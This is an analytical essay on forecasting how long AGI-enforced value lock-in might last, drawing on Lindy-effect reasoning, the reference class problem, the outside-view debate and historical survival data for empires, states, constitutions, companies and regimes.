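The US Constitution is a harder case, because a lock-in might continue something that began with it. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill suggests that the American Founders may turn out to have made some of their values last an extremely long time. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence, AGI might enforce institutions based on the liberal values the Founders wrote into the Constitution.

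Whether a lock-in would continue something that already exists depends on how narrowly we define that thing. The Constitution of 1789 protected slavery, so a set of permitted values must be very wide to include both the original version and today's. We could plausibly count the years since 1789 toward the age of a lock-in that allowed that much change, but not toward the age of one that fixed present-day liberal values in detail, because those values are much younger.

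A bigger problem is that AGI enforcement could remove the flexibility that probably helped the Founders' values last. Later generations could amend and reinterpret those values and persuade their children to accept the result. MacAskill compares reloading the original AGI to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the Constitution in place of the Supreme Court. If those ghosts had held that power since 1789, the Constitution might have changed less and lost its public support long ago. Its survival is therefore weak evidence that a version no one could revise would last.

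The record is more relevant if people could still abandon the constitution after AGI, because Americans have long had that power without using it. Suppose Gott's 1 in 4,200 is the chance that people wouldn't abandon it in the next million years. If AGI left this danger unchanged and added others, such as drift in its own values, 1 in 4,200 would be an upper limit on the chance that the institution survived. If AGI made people much less likely to abandon the constitution, the true chance could be far higher. We can't tell from the Constitution's age which case is closer to the truth.

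Using this example also introduces a selection effect. The Constitution comes to mind because it is still in force, whereas the French constitution of 1791 lasted about a year.

Even a long record from the lock-in itself might not settle how long it would last, because the methods that preserved the institution through its first century might be of little use a million years later. *Until the stars burn out*, the forum post that models lock-in with a yearly chance of ending, predicts that this chance will be relatively high while the AI is weak and has competitors on Earth. The chance should then fall as the AI takes control and expands into space, and rise again if the AI meets other civilisations.

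### A history of constant change

Arguments from age can also count against lock-in. MacAskill considers the objection that civilisation has always been in flux, and that almost nothing people did in the past had effects that were both persistent and dependent on their choices. On this view, we should expect the flux to continue and undo any attempt at lock-in.

Gott's rule supports only part of this objection. If values have been changing for as long as the species has existed, the rule gives a 1 in 2,000 chance that the flux ends within a century. If we count only the 5,000 years that Laplace allowed for history, the chance is 2%. These figures are hard to reconcile with MacAskill's view that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be. But the rule gives no reason to expect the flux to go on indefinitely. The chance that it lasts another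 million years is only 1 in 6 if we count from the start of the species, and 1 in 200 if we count from the start of history. The flux could end through extinction instead of lock-in.

MacAskill replies that past change doesn't imply future change. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always settles in a slot.

This shows that the objection isn't conclusive, but not that civilisation is like a roulette wheel. We know that the ball will settle because we understand friction and have seen many spins, but nobody has seen a civilisation settle. The weather hasn't settled in billions of years, and it will keep changing while the Sun supplies it with energy. Whether values will settle depends on whether the things that change them will run out.

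MacAskill argues that new technology could remove three limits on rulers' ability to preserve their values: they die, they can't fully determine the values of the next generation, and they can't build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes after their death. He adds that technology could also prevent rebellions and make mistakes rarer, and that inventions will stop upsetting the existing order once society has discovered nearly everything there is to discover. The Cold Takes blog post *Weak point in most important century* makes a similar case about digital people, or minds that run as software, who need not age. Many past leaders would have made features of their societies permanent if they could, but they aged and died, and a lot changed each time power passed to their children or allies.

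These are good reasons to expect less change, but an extremely long lock-in requires almost no change. Suppose that the old causes of change together gave a society's dominant values a 1% chance of being displaced each year. If technology removed 99% of that risk, the values would have a median lifetime of about 6,900 years. Technology would have to remove 99.993% of the risk to give them an even chance of lasting a million years. One surviving cause, such as rivalry between great powers, could easily pose more risk than the remaining 0.007%.

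MacAskill expects AGI to compress a great deal of technological change into years or decades, and he thinks some of it could upset the balance of power. The flux would therefore get worse before it stopped, just as the first attempts at lock-in were beginning.

Both sides can use historical evidence only if the causes behind it would still operate under AGI. Someone who dismisses the history of changing values because AGI would remove its causes can't also treat the Constitution's 237 years as direct evidence of how long an AGI-enforced version would last. A sceptic who cites that history of change has to say which of its causes would remain.

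### Coming upon a lock-in already under way

Arguments from age could become useful to someone who came across a lock-in long after it began and knew little else about it. This might be a visitor from another civilisation, or perhaps someone born under the lock-in whose rulers had concealed how it worked. Ord thinks "as long again" may even be the best possible estimate such a person could make of how much longer the lock-in will last.

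Astronomers have applied the Lindy effect to a similar situation. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) uses it to model how long alien technologies produce detectable signals. The paper makes the probability density of a lifetime L proportional to L^(−α). An α of 1 gives the scale-free prior. Higher values make long lifetimes rarer, which fits the paper's argument that energy demands limit lifetimes. The model assumes that alien technologies develop similarly to ours. Even after detecting a signal, an astronomer might not know when it began, and so would have no age from which to predict its future.

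Knowing that an institution is very old can greatly reduce disagreement about how long it will last. Suppose the three analysts from the previous section discover that the institution is 10 million years old and still assume a constant hazard rate.

| Prior | At founding: chance of a million years | At 10 million years: chance of a million more | At 10 million years: chance of a billion more |
|---|---|---|---|
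| Uniform, 0 to 1% | 0.01% | 91% | 1% |
| Log-uniform, floor 1 in 100 million | 29% | 95% | 1 in 500,000 |
| Log-uniform, floor 1 in a trillion | 57% | 99% | 58% |

At the founding, the analysts' estimates for a million years differed by a factor of more than 5,000, but now they nearly agree. Gott's rule also gives 91%. For a billion years, the analysts still disagree as much as they did at the founding. Age is most useful for forecasts that are short compared with the age.

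How the observer came to find the lock-in still matters. If the lock-in expands through space at a steady speed, its age when it reaches a given planet depends only on the distance. The inhabitants would meet it at that age whether it was about to collapse or had a trillion years left, much as the tour-bus visitor would have seen the same ten minutes of either kind of eruption. They could infer that it had survived the journey, which is evidence against high hazard rates, but they couldn't treat the meeting as a random moment in its life. They might also threaten it, so its hazard rate could rise just as outsiders first learned its age.

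## What it means to have no reference class

Without a usable age, a forecaster would normally turn to the record of similar cases, called a reference class. People often say that locked-in values have no reference class. They may mean that nothing similar has ever existed, that too many things are somewhat similar, or that the similar things are too young or survived in the wrong way. Each problem needs a different remedy.

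### Why even ordinary cases are difficult

A fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis wants to know his chance of reaching sixty-one. The logician John Venn pointed out in *The Logic of Chance* (1866) that any individual belongs to indefinitely many classes. This man is an Englishman, a fifty-year-old and a tuberculosis patient, and each class gives a different estimate of his chance. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach named this the problem of the reference class and advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

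That advice is sensible for the Englishman if there are records of enough people like him. But the narrowest class for a constitution that an AGI enforces is empty, so the forecaster has to widen it to get any statistics. They could drop the AGI and look at constitutions, or drop the constitution and look at software. Neither class contains the other, so Reichenbach's rule doesn't favour either.

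We can't calculate a combined failure rate from the two records either. Suppose that constitutions fail at 2% a year and software systems at 10%. Things that are both could fail at 6%, 0% or 50%, because they are too rare to have affected either average. Reichenbach recognised this gap and advised collecting more cases that belong to both classes. Here that would mean waiting for AGIs to enforce many constitutions and for some of those constitutions to fail.

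The problem might seem to concern only people who define probability as a frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it arises under every main interpretation:

- On the classical interpretation, a probability is a share of equally possible cases, and it depends on how one divides up the cases.
- On the logical interpretation, it is the support that some evidence gives a hypothesis, so one has to choose the evidence and the language that describes it.
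- On the propensity interpretation, it is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, and one has to say which features define the set-up.
- On the subjective interpretation, it is a degree of belief. This avoids the problem if any consistent set of beliefs will do, but then it gives no guidance about what to believe. If beliefs ought to match known frequencies, one must again ask which frequencies.

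Hájek concludes that the basic notion is the probability of one thing given another, rather than the probability of a thing on its own. So we can't escape the problem by calling the forecast for a lock-in a degree of belief. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) applies the same point to other single cases, and argues that the real difficulty is deciding which objective facts should constrain our beliefs. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can make the problem much smaller for someone who makes a great many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case, which is what a global lock-in would be.

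### Four situations with one name

The simplest way to lack a reference class is for no similar case to exist. An AI-enforced constitution has no precedent if a similar case must involve an AGI, but it does have precedents if any text meant to bind later generations counts. How similar the cases must be depends partly on how far ahead we are forecasting. The people who establish a lock-in, and the rivals who might overthrow it before the AGI is secure, will resemble the founders and rivals of past regimes, and that may be enough to forecast the first ten years.

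A forecaster may instead find that too many classes fit and that they give different estimates. An AI-enforced constitution is a constitution, but it might also rule like an empire, preserve a doctrine like a religion, run as software and last as long as a species. Most constitutions have ended within decades, whereas a typical mammal species lasts around a million years. The forecaster then has plenty of evidence, but it doesn't show which class to use.

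Sometimes a class is suitable, but its members are too young to show how long they can last. The US Constitution, by most counts the oldest written national constitution still in force, has lasted about 240 years, or 1/4,200 of a million years. Software has existed for about eighty years. A thousand more constitutions of the same age wouldn't help much, because none of them would have faced the dangers that appear only later.

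The members of a class may also have survived for reasons that the new case lacks. In *The Weak Inside View*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) warns against extending a pattern across a change in its causes. His example is Moore's law, the steady growth of computing power, which depended on engineers who thought at human speed. Extending the same curve past the arrival of superintelligence assumes that computing power would grow at the same rate after much faster minds had replaced the engineers. The same warning applies to causes of failure that AGI might remove, such as the deaths of rulers.

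| Class | What it shares with an AI-enforced constitution | Why its record may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutions | A text meant to bind later generations | Too young, and people could amend them |
| Empires | Power over rivals | Rulers died, and some rivals always remained |
| Religions | A doctrine that outlives its founders | Believers reinterpreted the doctrine |
| Software | Exact copying | Too young, and its owners keep altering it |
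| Species | Lifetimes on the relevant scale | They survive by reproducing and adapting, and preserve no values |

An AI-enforced constitution is in all four situations to some extent. Past constitutions and regimes are a reasonable guide to its first few decades, because many of the things that ended them could still end it. Species are the only class in the table with lifetimes long enough to inform an estimate over a million years, but they are also the poorest match.

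### Classes of observers

The doomsday argument of Carter and Leslie also depends on a reference class, but one made up of observers. It treats each of us as a random one of all the humans who will ever live. Suppose the total number of humans will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and both seem equally likely at first. Being roughly the 60-billionth human is a thousand times more probable if the total is 200 billion, so the odds become a thousand to one in favour of the smaller number.

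The result depends on who counts as an observer. A comment on the online forum post *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI Timelines* counts only people interested in when AGI will arrive. If their number grows exponentially until AGI arrives, half of them live within the last doubling, so a random member of the group should expect AGI soon. The choice of observers is separate from the record of past institutions, and we couldn't settle it even with a perfect record.

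### The dispute over the outside view

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished the inside view, a forecast based on the details of a case, from the outside view, a forecast based on the record of similar cases. Kahneman once belonged to a team that expected to finish writing a school curriculum in about two years but took eight. After the team made this estimate, one member recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years.

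Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, developed this into a procedure in which planners choose a class of past projects, find the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project within it. Guidance he helped write for the British government in 2004 applied the procedure to rail projects. Planners willing to accept a one-in-five chance of going over budget were to add 57% to their cost estimate.

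Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether the method can extend to technology without precedent. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, raised Kahneman and Tversky's distinction on a futurists' mailing list. Yudkowsky answered that no past situation was similar enough to AGI for an outside view of when it would arrive. Hanson then proposed a reference class for such cases, made up of predictions of events that the forecaster called unprecedented. We could count how many came true, and how soon. Yudkowsky (2005), in a reply under the same title, objected that whoever picks this class already has a good idea of what it will show. No existing source lists its members, so the choice of examples would introduce further bias.

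By 2008 Hanson was using a different class, past jumps in the rate of growth. He counted perhaps four: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. The human population doubled about every 230,000 years in the age of hunting and about every 860 years under farming, while the modern economy doubles about every 15 years. From these figures Hanson projected that after the next jump the economy would double every week to every month. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he defends the attempt by arguing that economists often make insightful forecasts about unprecedented situations. But he gave a chance of a quarter to a half that the series wouldn't continue roughly as before.

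Yudkowsky calls arguments over which reference class to use "reference class tennis". In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), he describes a critic who classed the idea of an intelligence explosion with beliefs in a coming new world, which had supposedly never come true. Yudkowsky could instead class it with the origin of life, and conclude that people who expect things to continue as before will look far too cautious. Whatever happens, someone can claim afterwards that the class that fits the outcome was the right one.

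He accepts that the outside view works for homework and Christmas shopping. In one experiment, people who made detailed shopping plans expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and those who didn't expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before. But these tasks are repeated draws "from the same barrel", where past cases differ from the next one no more than they differ from each other. The outside view's success on such tasks is very little evidence that comparing self-improving AI to farming will predict better than trying to work out what such an AI would do.

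Hanson's best reply is that nobody reasons without comparisons. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, he points out that we judge a hammer by its mass when we carry it and by its conductivity when lightning is near. Each feature is useful for a particular purpose, and neither is deeper than the other. A causal model also includes some features and leaves out the rest. Hanson prefers the concepts of growth economics because thousands of researchers have tested them over decades, whereas Yudkowsky had largely developed his own concepts himself. Yudkowsky responds that deciding farming and AI belong in the same class already requires a causal view.

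Yudkowsky's 2008 dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* contains another good argument for Hanson's side. The character Plato says that a poor outside view may still be the best estimate available. He adds that two people who discuss mechanisms may agree more easily, but they may agree on a mistake.

For problems that are new in kind, Yudkowsky recommends the "Weak Inside View", which means imagining the causal process and drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions, and only where the evidence strongly favors one side. A forecaster using this approach might conclude that an AGI restored from exact copies should drift less than a succession of human rulers, but couldn't conclude that its hazard rate is below 7 in 10 million a year, as an even chance of lasting a million years requires. If Yudkowsky is right, neither the inside view nor the outside view can yet supply a lifetime in years. Hanson's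 approach can supply one, but it would depend heavily on whether the forecaster classed the lock-in with governments or with things that copy themselves.

Part of the disagreement is about words. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, lists the things people call the outside view. Besides forecasting from reference classes, they include extending trends, deferring to experts, correcting for bias by intuition, and dismissing whatever sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of AI timelines appears on both his outside-view list and his inside-view list. Kokotajlo estimates that only about a fifth of uses of the term involve a reference class, yet the others benefit from the good reputation of reference-class forecasting. He proposes that people name the specific method they are using.

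One reviewer objects that people misuse the word "truth" too, and that a milder request to be specific would be enough. Another commenter still finds it helpful to distinguish between reasoning based on patterns and reasoning based on mechanisms. Kokotajlo's advice is useful for lock-in because "On the outside view, nothing lasts a million years" could refer to a dataset of governments or to a feeling that the idea is absurd, and others could check only the dataset.

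### Weighting several classes

*Model Combination and Adjustment*, an online post, recommends using several reference classes and speaking of "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". The simplest way to combine classes is to take a weighted average of their survival functions.

Suppose that an analyst is 95% confident that a lock-in will behave like a class with a constant hazard rate of 1% a year. The other 5% goes to a class with a rate of one in a million. Then

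S(t) = 0.95e^(−0.01t) + 0.05e^(−0.000001t).

| Years | Chance of lasting that long | Share from the durable class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5% |
| 100 | 40% | 13% |
| 500 | 5.6% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 5.0% | 99.9% |
| 1 million | 1.8% | practically 100% |

The durable class supplies more than half of the surviving probability after about 294 years, and nearly all of it after a thousand. Weitzman found the same effect with discount rates. The analyst's forecast for a million years is the weight on the durable class multiplied by that class's chance of lasting that long, so halving the weight halves the forecast. Studying the fragile class more carefully would hardly change the forecast, which would still be 1.8% if that class's hazard rate were 0.1% instead of 1%.

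The forecast therefore relies on the class about which the analyst was least confident, and on a weight that comes from judgement.

Averaging the survival functions also assumes that the lock-in will behave entirely like one class or entirely like the other. But the same lock-in could face both dangers, since people might abandon it as they abandon constitutions, and natural disasters might end it as they end species. If these dangers are independent, their hazard rates add to just over 1% a year, and the chance of lasting a million years is effectively zero. Before choosing weights, an analyst has to decide whether the classes are alternative descriptions of the lock-in or represent separate dangers to it.

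### Learning how much classes differ

A hierarchical model replaces some of that judgement with data. It treats each class's typical lifetime as a draw from a wider distribution, and uses the known classes to estimate that distribution's centre and spread. It then treats AI-enforced constitutions as a new class whose typical lifetime is drawn from the same distribution.

Suppose, in round figures, that the typical lifetime is 10 years for software, 20 for constitutions, 200 for empires, 2,000 for religions and a million for species. Suppose also that the logarithms of these lifetimes follow a bell curve, and that the analyst starts with a standard uninformative prior for its centre and width. A new class then has about an 11% chance of a typical lifetime above a million years. If species are left out, the chance falls to 2%.

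The model makes the spread between classes explicit, which is an advantage over picking one class. But the analyst still chose the five classes, and has to treat the new class as though it came from the same population. With so few classes, the analyst also has to assume the shape of the bell curve's tail and can barely test that assumption.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson sets his first-trial probability by listing several reference classes that might be relevant, deriving a rough limit or estimate from each, and weighing them by relevance. His four classes for the arrival of AGI give the following figures.

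| Class | Chance of success in the first year | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | More than 1 in 3,000; 1 in 300 as a conservative estimate, 1 in 50 as an optimistic one | Most informative |
| High-impact technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | Less than 1 in 100 | Weakly informative |
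| Developments that transformed work and society | Less than 1 in 130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least informative |

Davidson finds mathematical conjectures, the class with the best data, the least relevant. He considers all four arguments fairly weak, and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. His central figure is 1 in 300, which he gets for the first class by judging that a serious field has a 25% chance of success within a century. Because he starts from such a long period, it makes almost no difference whether a trial lasts a month or a year, so the method avoids the dispute between Ada and Byron.

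Another input, the number of "virtual successes", sets how quickly the forecaster learns from experience. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(N + n/v). Davidson suggests a value between 0.5 and 1 for AGI. Lower values suit a forecaster who thinks several very different reference classes are relevant.

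For a lock-in, the "success" would be its end. Suppose the chance that it ends in the first year is 1 in 300. Using 0.5 virtual successes instead of 1 lowers the chance that it ends within a century only from 25% to 23%, but raises the chance that it lasts a million years by a factor of about 40, from about 0.03% to 1.2%. Davidson could treat the number of virtual successes as a minor input because he wanted a forecast for 2036.

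Like Haldane, Davidson reserves some probability for a run that never ends. His central forecast gives a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, which only slightly lowers its chance of arriving by 2036. Assigning the same 10% to permanent lock-in would put the chance that locked-in values last a million years above 10%, whatever the reference classes suggested.

A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines*, a summary of Davidson's work, objects that a "first trial" at building AGI has no clear meaning, let alone a sensible probability. The first year of an institution's life is easier to define, but institutions are unusually likely to end in that year, so their chance of ending then may be a poor guide to later years.

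### Ranges in place of one number

An analyst who can't justify a single weight can use a range of weights, which is called imprecise probability. In the two-class example, weights between 1% and 20% on the durable class give a 0.4% to 7.4% chance of lasting a million years. The range shows how much the answer depends on judgement, and a single figure of 1.8% doesn't show this.

Evidence can narrow the range, though not at first. If the institution survives for 500 years, the weight on the durable class rises to between 60% and 97%, and the chance of lasting another million years rises to between 22% and 36%. That range is wider in percentage points than it was at the founding. After 1,000 years, both ends are close to 37%.

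One drawback of using a range is that it may not settle a decision. A policy could be worth funding if the chance is 7.4% and a waste of money if it is 0.4%, so the decision-maker needs a further rule, such as preparing for the worst case. The ends of the range are also precise numbers that somebody has to defend. Allowing every weight from 0 to 100% avoids that problem, but then the range will never narrow, however long the values survive, because an analyst who starts with no weight on the durable class will never give it any.

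## How long past institutions have lasted

The last example used made-up hazard rates for the fragile and durable classes. Researchers have measured hazard rates for several real classes by collecting the dates when each member began and ended. These classes differ in their typical lifetimes and in whether the hazard rate rises, falls or stays level with age.

### Level, rising and falling hazard rates

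Samuel Arbesman studied 41 empires from between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. His 2011 results, described in Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*, fit a constant hazard rate with a mean lifetime of about 220 years. Ciliberti (2025) checked this in *On the Life Cycle of Empires* with 168 empires from the past five thousand years. A constant rate fit again, but with a mean of 298 years. The median was 210 years, close to the 207 years that a constant rate with that mean predicts.

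Centuries of experience made an empire no safer. Ciliberti suggests this is because an empire competes with neighbours that are also adapting, so it has to keep improving just to hold its position. Van Valen called this the Red Queen effect in his work on extinction.

Another study, *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* (2026), fits a common curve of growth, peak and decline to the territory of several empires. The curve describes an empire's size at each stage of its life, not its chance of ending, although the title recalls Gompertz's law of human mortality. Size may also give little warning of an empire's end, since Ciliberti found that empires lasting less than 300 years typically ended without shrinking first.

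States seem to follow a different pattern. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues found in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023) that premodern states' risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. The pattern appears in two databases, MOROS (324 states) and Seshat (291 polities), according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024). Possible reasons for the rise include environmental damage and growing inequality, which might slowly weaken a state. Because the risk stopped rising, a few states could last far longer than usual. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, keeps doubling every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

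The hazard rate for constitutions rises and then falls with age. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) identified 792 national constitutions since 1789 and estimated that more than half of all constitutions don't last 20 years. An extract from their later book, in I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), puts the peak risk at about age 15, followed by a steady decline. They compare this with the Norwegian divorce rate, which follows the same pattern but peaks sooner.

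Companies look more like empires. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) used sales reports from over 25,000 companies on North American stock markets. It found that, after a safer first few years, the hazard rate hardly changed with age in any business sector.

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, compiled the start and end dates of 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. Military regimes failed at about 13% a year and monarchies at about 2%, though the monarchy figure is based on only 19 cases. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, cover more than 1,900 regimes, including democracies, and note that regimes are typically most fragile when young.

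| Class and study | Sample | What counts as an end | Typical lifetime | Hazard rate with age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empires (Arbesman) | 41 empires, 3000 BCE to 600 CE | End date in an older compilation of empires | Mean 220 years | Level |
| Empires (Ciliberti) | 168 empires, past 5,000 years | End date in historical reference works | Mean 298 years, median 210 | Level |
| Premodern states (Scheffer and colleagues) | 324 states and 291 polities | Major change in form, function or sovereignty, including some new dynasties | Mean about 200 years | Rises for two centuries, then level |
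| National constitutions (Elkins and colleagues) | 792 constitutions, 1789 to 2006 | Suspension, or replacement outside the amendment procedure | Median 19 years | Rises until about age 15, then falls |
| Listed companies (Daepp and colleagues) | Over 25,000 companies, 1950 to 2009 | Company stops reporting sales, often after a merger | Median about 10 years | Roughly level |
| Autocratic regimes (Geddes and colleagues) | 280 regimes, 1946 to 2010 | Change in the basic rules on who can lead | Median 14 years; 8 for military and personalist regimes | Highest when young, in the wider data of Djuve and colleagues |

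We therefore can't assume that the Lindy effect holds for institutions in general. It would give a 400-year-old empire an even chance of lasting another 400 years, whereas a constant hazard rate with a mean lifespan of 220 years gives an even chance of only another 152. The effect is reversed for a state in its first two centuries, because its hazard rate rises with age. Constitutions show a weak Lindy effect after age 15. Their hazard rate falls by about a quarter between the ages of 15 and 50, but Gott's rule requires a fall of 70%.

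The hazard rate of regimes may fall over time only because the fragile ones fail first, as with Vaupel and Yashin's convicts. If a group starts with equal numbers of military regimes and monarchies, which fail at constant rates of 13% and 2% a year, its combined rate falls from 7.5% to 3.1% in twenty years. Real datasets mix many types of regime. For example, *Institutional Characteristics and Regime Survival* (Knutsen and Nygård, 2015) finds that semi-democracies are less durable than either democracies or autocracies.

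A regime's risk of breaking down may depend on the historical period as well as the regime's age. Djuve and colleagues find that about 20% of all regimes broke down in 1848, when revolutions spread across Europe, but 1% to 5% a year did between 1880 and the First World War. One crisis can end many regimes at once, so a sample of 1,900 regimes contains less information than 1,900 independent trials would. A lock-in that begins in an unusually calm or turbulent period could have a hazard rate far from the historical average.

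### Cases still running

About a quarter of the constitutions and companies in these samples, and a fifth of the autocratic regimes, still existed when the data ended. Statisticians call these lifetimes censored, because we know only that they exceed the age reached by then. Leaving them out makes a class of institutions look shorter-lived than it is, since the most durable members are the most likely to still exist.

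When Daepp and colleagues used only companies that both appeared and disappeared during the period studied, they got a half-life of 7 years. Methods that included the surviving companies gave 10.5 to 12 years. The difference matters more over longer periods. At a hazard rate of about 10% a year, close to their estimate without the survivors, Daepp and colleagues calculate that none of 100 million companies would reach the age of 200. At 5.8% a year, one of their estimates with the survivors included, about 900 would. At either rate, it is extremely unlikely that any would last as long as Kongo Gumi, a Japanese company reportedly founded in 578 that went into liquidation in 2006.

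Censoring also affects simple counts. Only 14 of the 900 national constitutions ever enacted had lasted 100 years by 2014, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014). But many of the others had been enacted less than a century earlier, so 14 in 900 is too low an estimate of a new constitution's chance of lasting that long.

Scheffer and colleagues largely avoid the problem by studying only premodern states, whose endings are known, so their results may not apply to modern ones.

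### Cases nobody recorded

Short-lived institutions leave fewer traces. The database that Daepp and colleagues used shows almost no companies disappearing in its first twenty years, and every company listed in 1950 survived for at least 19 more years. Companies fail more often than that in real markets, so the database must have left out some that failed early. The researchers repeated their analysis using only data from 1975 onward and got similar results.

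Djuve and colleagues had a second person independently compile a list of Bolivia's regimes, and that person missed two regime changes in the 1930s that the first had found in a single source. Historians of earlier periods can't easily make such a check. If coups can nearly disappear from the record within a century, many ancient kingdoms that lasted only a few years probably have too. If empires had a constant hazard rate and a true mean lifespan of 220 years, a record that missed every empire lasting less than 50 years would show a mean of 270.

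Rules about what to include can have a similar effect. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp 2024) counts something as a state only if its institutions could function without relying on the ruler's charisma. This excludes conquests that fell apart when the conqueror died, so young states look safer than young conquests were. Similarly, Daepp and colleagues start counting when a company first reports sales to investors, by which time it has usually survived its founding and raised money. These rules could explain part of the low early risk in both datasets, but they are less likely to explain why the risk to states kept rising throughout their second century.

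The same bias affects anyone who reasons from familiar examples, such as the US Constitution. The political blog Abandoned Footnotes observes that long-lasting patterns of authority shape most of political life, even though most patterns are short-lived.

### Endings that depend on the definition

Geddes and colleagues treat the rule of the two Pahlavi shahs in Iran, from 1925 to 1979, as one regime. Djuve and colleagues divide the same years into three regimes, with breaks at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953. For the same countries and years, Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes, while Geddes and colleagues count 487 autocratic regimes and democratic periods. The average regime in Djuve and colleagues' data is therefore about half as long.

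How long a state lasted depends on what counts as its end. The Byzantine Empire could have ended in 1204, when the Fourth Crusade captured Constantinople, or in 1453, when the Ottomans conquered the city. MOROS gives low and high estimates where historians disagree. It also records an ending when Rome changed from a republic to an empire, and when one Chinese dynasty replaced another through a coup. Kemp hopes to separate real collapses from changes of ruling elite in a later version.

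The definition of a company's "death" can affect the estimated lifetime more than any statistical correction. Mergers and acquisitions account for 45% of the deaths in the data, while bankruptcy and liquidation together account for 8%. If these causes are independent and the overall hazard rate is 5.8% a year, the rate for bankruptcy and liquidation alone is about 0.46%, which implies a median lifetime of about 150 years instead of 12. Anyone comparing a lock-in with companies first has to decide whether being absorbed by a larger organisation would end it.

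### Organisations that outlast their values

None of these studies measures how long values last. Elkins and colleagues come closest, because they compared the content of successive constitutions across 92 features. Amended constitutions correlated with the previous version at 0.98 and replacements at only 0.53, so a replacement usually brings substantial change. Both patterns have exceptions. South Korea has completely overhauled its constitution through the official amendment procedure, which doesn't count as the end of a constitution. The Dominican Republic has had 29 constitutions since 1844, but Elkins and colleagues describe its government as consistently authoritarian.

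The dictator Augusto Pinochet commissioned Chile's 1980 constitution to give his rule a permanent legal form. The constitution outlived his dictatorship, but only with significant amendments, and a democracy then governed under it. An institution can therefore last without preserving the values its founder wanted to lock in.

Being easy to change seems to help a constitution survive. Elkins and colleagues find that a flexible amendment procedure lowers the risk of replacement, and Ginsburg and Melton give the same reason for the survival of Norway's 1814 constitution. Timothy Lenton, who worked on the study of premodern states, told the University of Exeter that some past societies lasted much longer than usual, "but they had to reinvent themselves in the process". If so, the longest-lasting institutions in these datasets are disproportionately ones that changed, which is what a lock-in is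 meant to prevent.

The Catholic Church has lasted for nearly two thousand years, several times as long as a typical empire, and its creed goes back to the fourth century. In 1864 Pope Pius IX condemned the claim that everyone is free to adopt whichever religion they judge true. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared that everyone has a right to religious freedom. Some Catholics regard this as a development of earlier teaching and others as a reversal, but the policy that the Church asked governments to follow clearly changed. Depending on which values one picks, the Church is evidence that values can last for well over a millennium or that they can change greatly within about a century.

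### An empire at ten thousand years

Suppose an empire has a constant hazard rate and a mean lifetime of 220 years, as in Arbesman's data. Its chance of lasting 10,000 years is e^(−10,000/220), or about 2 in 10^20. With Ciliberti's mean of 298 years, the chance is about 3 in 10^15. The second chance is about 150,000 times the first, although the means differ by only about a third.

The assumption that the rate stays constant matters even more. If the rate is constant for the first 1,000 years and then falls in inverse proportion to age, the chance of reaching 10,000 years becomes about 3 in 10 million. Arbesman's data are hardly enough to distinguish these two possibilities, because a constant rate would give only a 35% chance that at least one of his 41 empires lasted 1,000 years.

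Ciliberti's larger sample offers weak evidence that some empires were unusually durable. If empires collapsed at a constant rate, we would expect about 0.2 empires in the sample to last 2,000 years, but two lasted about that long, Elam in Iran and the Pandyan dynasty in southern India. MOROS leaves out Elam, along with 29 other polities that either were not clearly states or had very uncertain dates. The evidence for a long tail therefore depends partly on whether Elam was a single state throughout.

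Even a perfectly measured hazard rate for empires would be weak evidence of how long an institution would last if its members didn't age and it had no rivals. All the empires in these samples had mortal rulers, and nearly all had rivals. The figure of 2 in 10^20 assumes that the same dangers continue at the same rate for 10,000 years. AGI might remove some of them, and the record can't show how low the rate would then be, because it contains no empire without them.

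The historical record is a more useful guide to institutions that keep human leaders. Djuve and colleagues find that a leader's natural death is the rarest way for a regime to end. The most common are coups and changes that the people in power guide themselves, such as turning a monarchy into a republic. Having no foreign rivals wouldn't prevent either. Longer-lived leaders might make both less frequent, but even a leader who never dies can face a coup or change their mind.

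Human leaders also have to hand over power. Haywood reports in *Here today, gone tomorrow?* that the reigns of Chinese emperors between 221 BCE and 1911 CE ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of 10 years. The average reign was therefore about 14 years, and an institution with similar turnover would go through almost 700 successions in 10,000 years. It would have an even chance of surviving them all only if the risk of failure at each was no more than 1 in 1,000. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the risk could be no more than 1 in 100,000.

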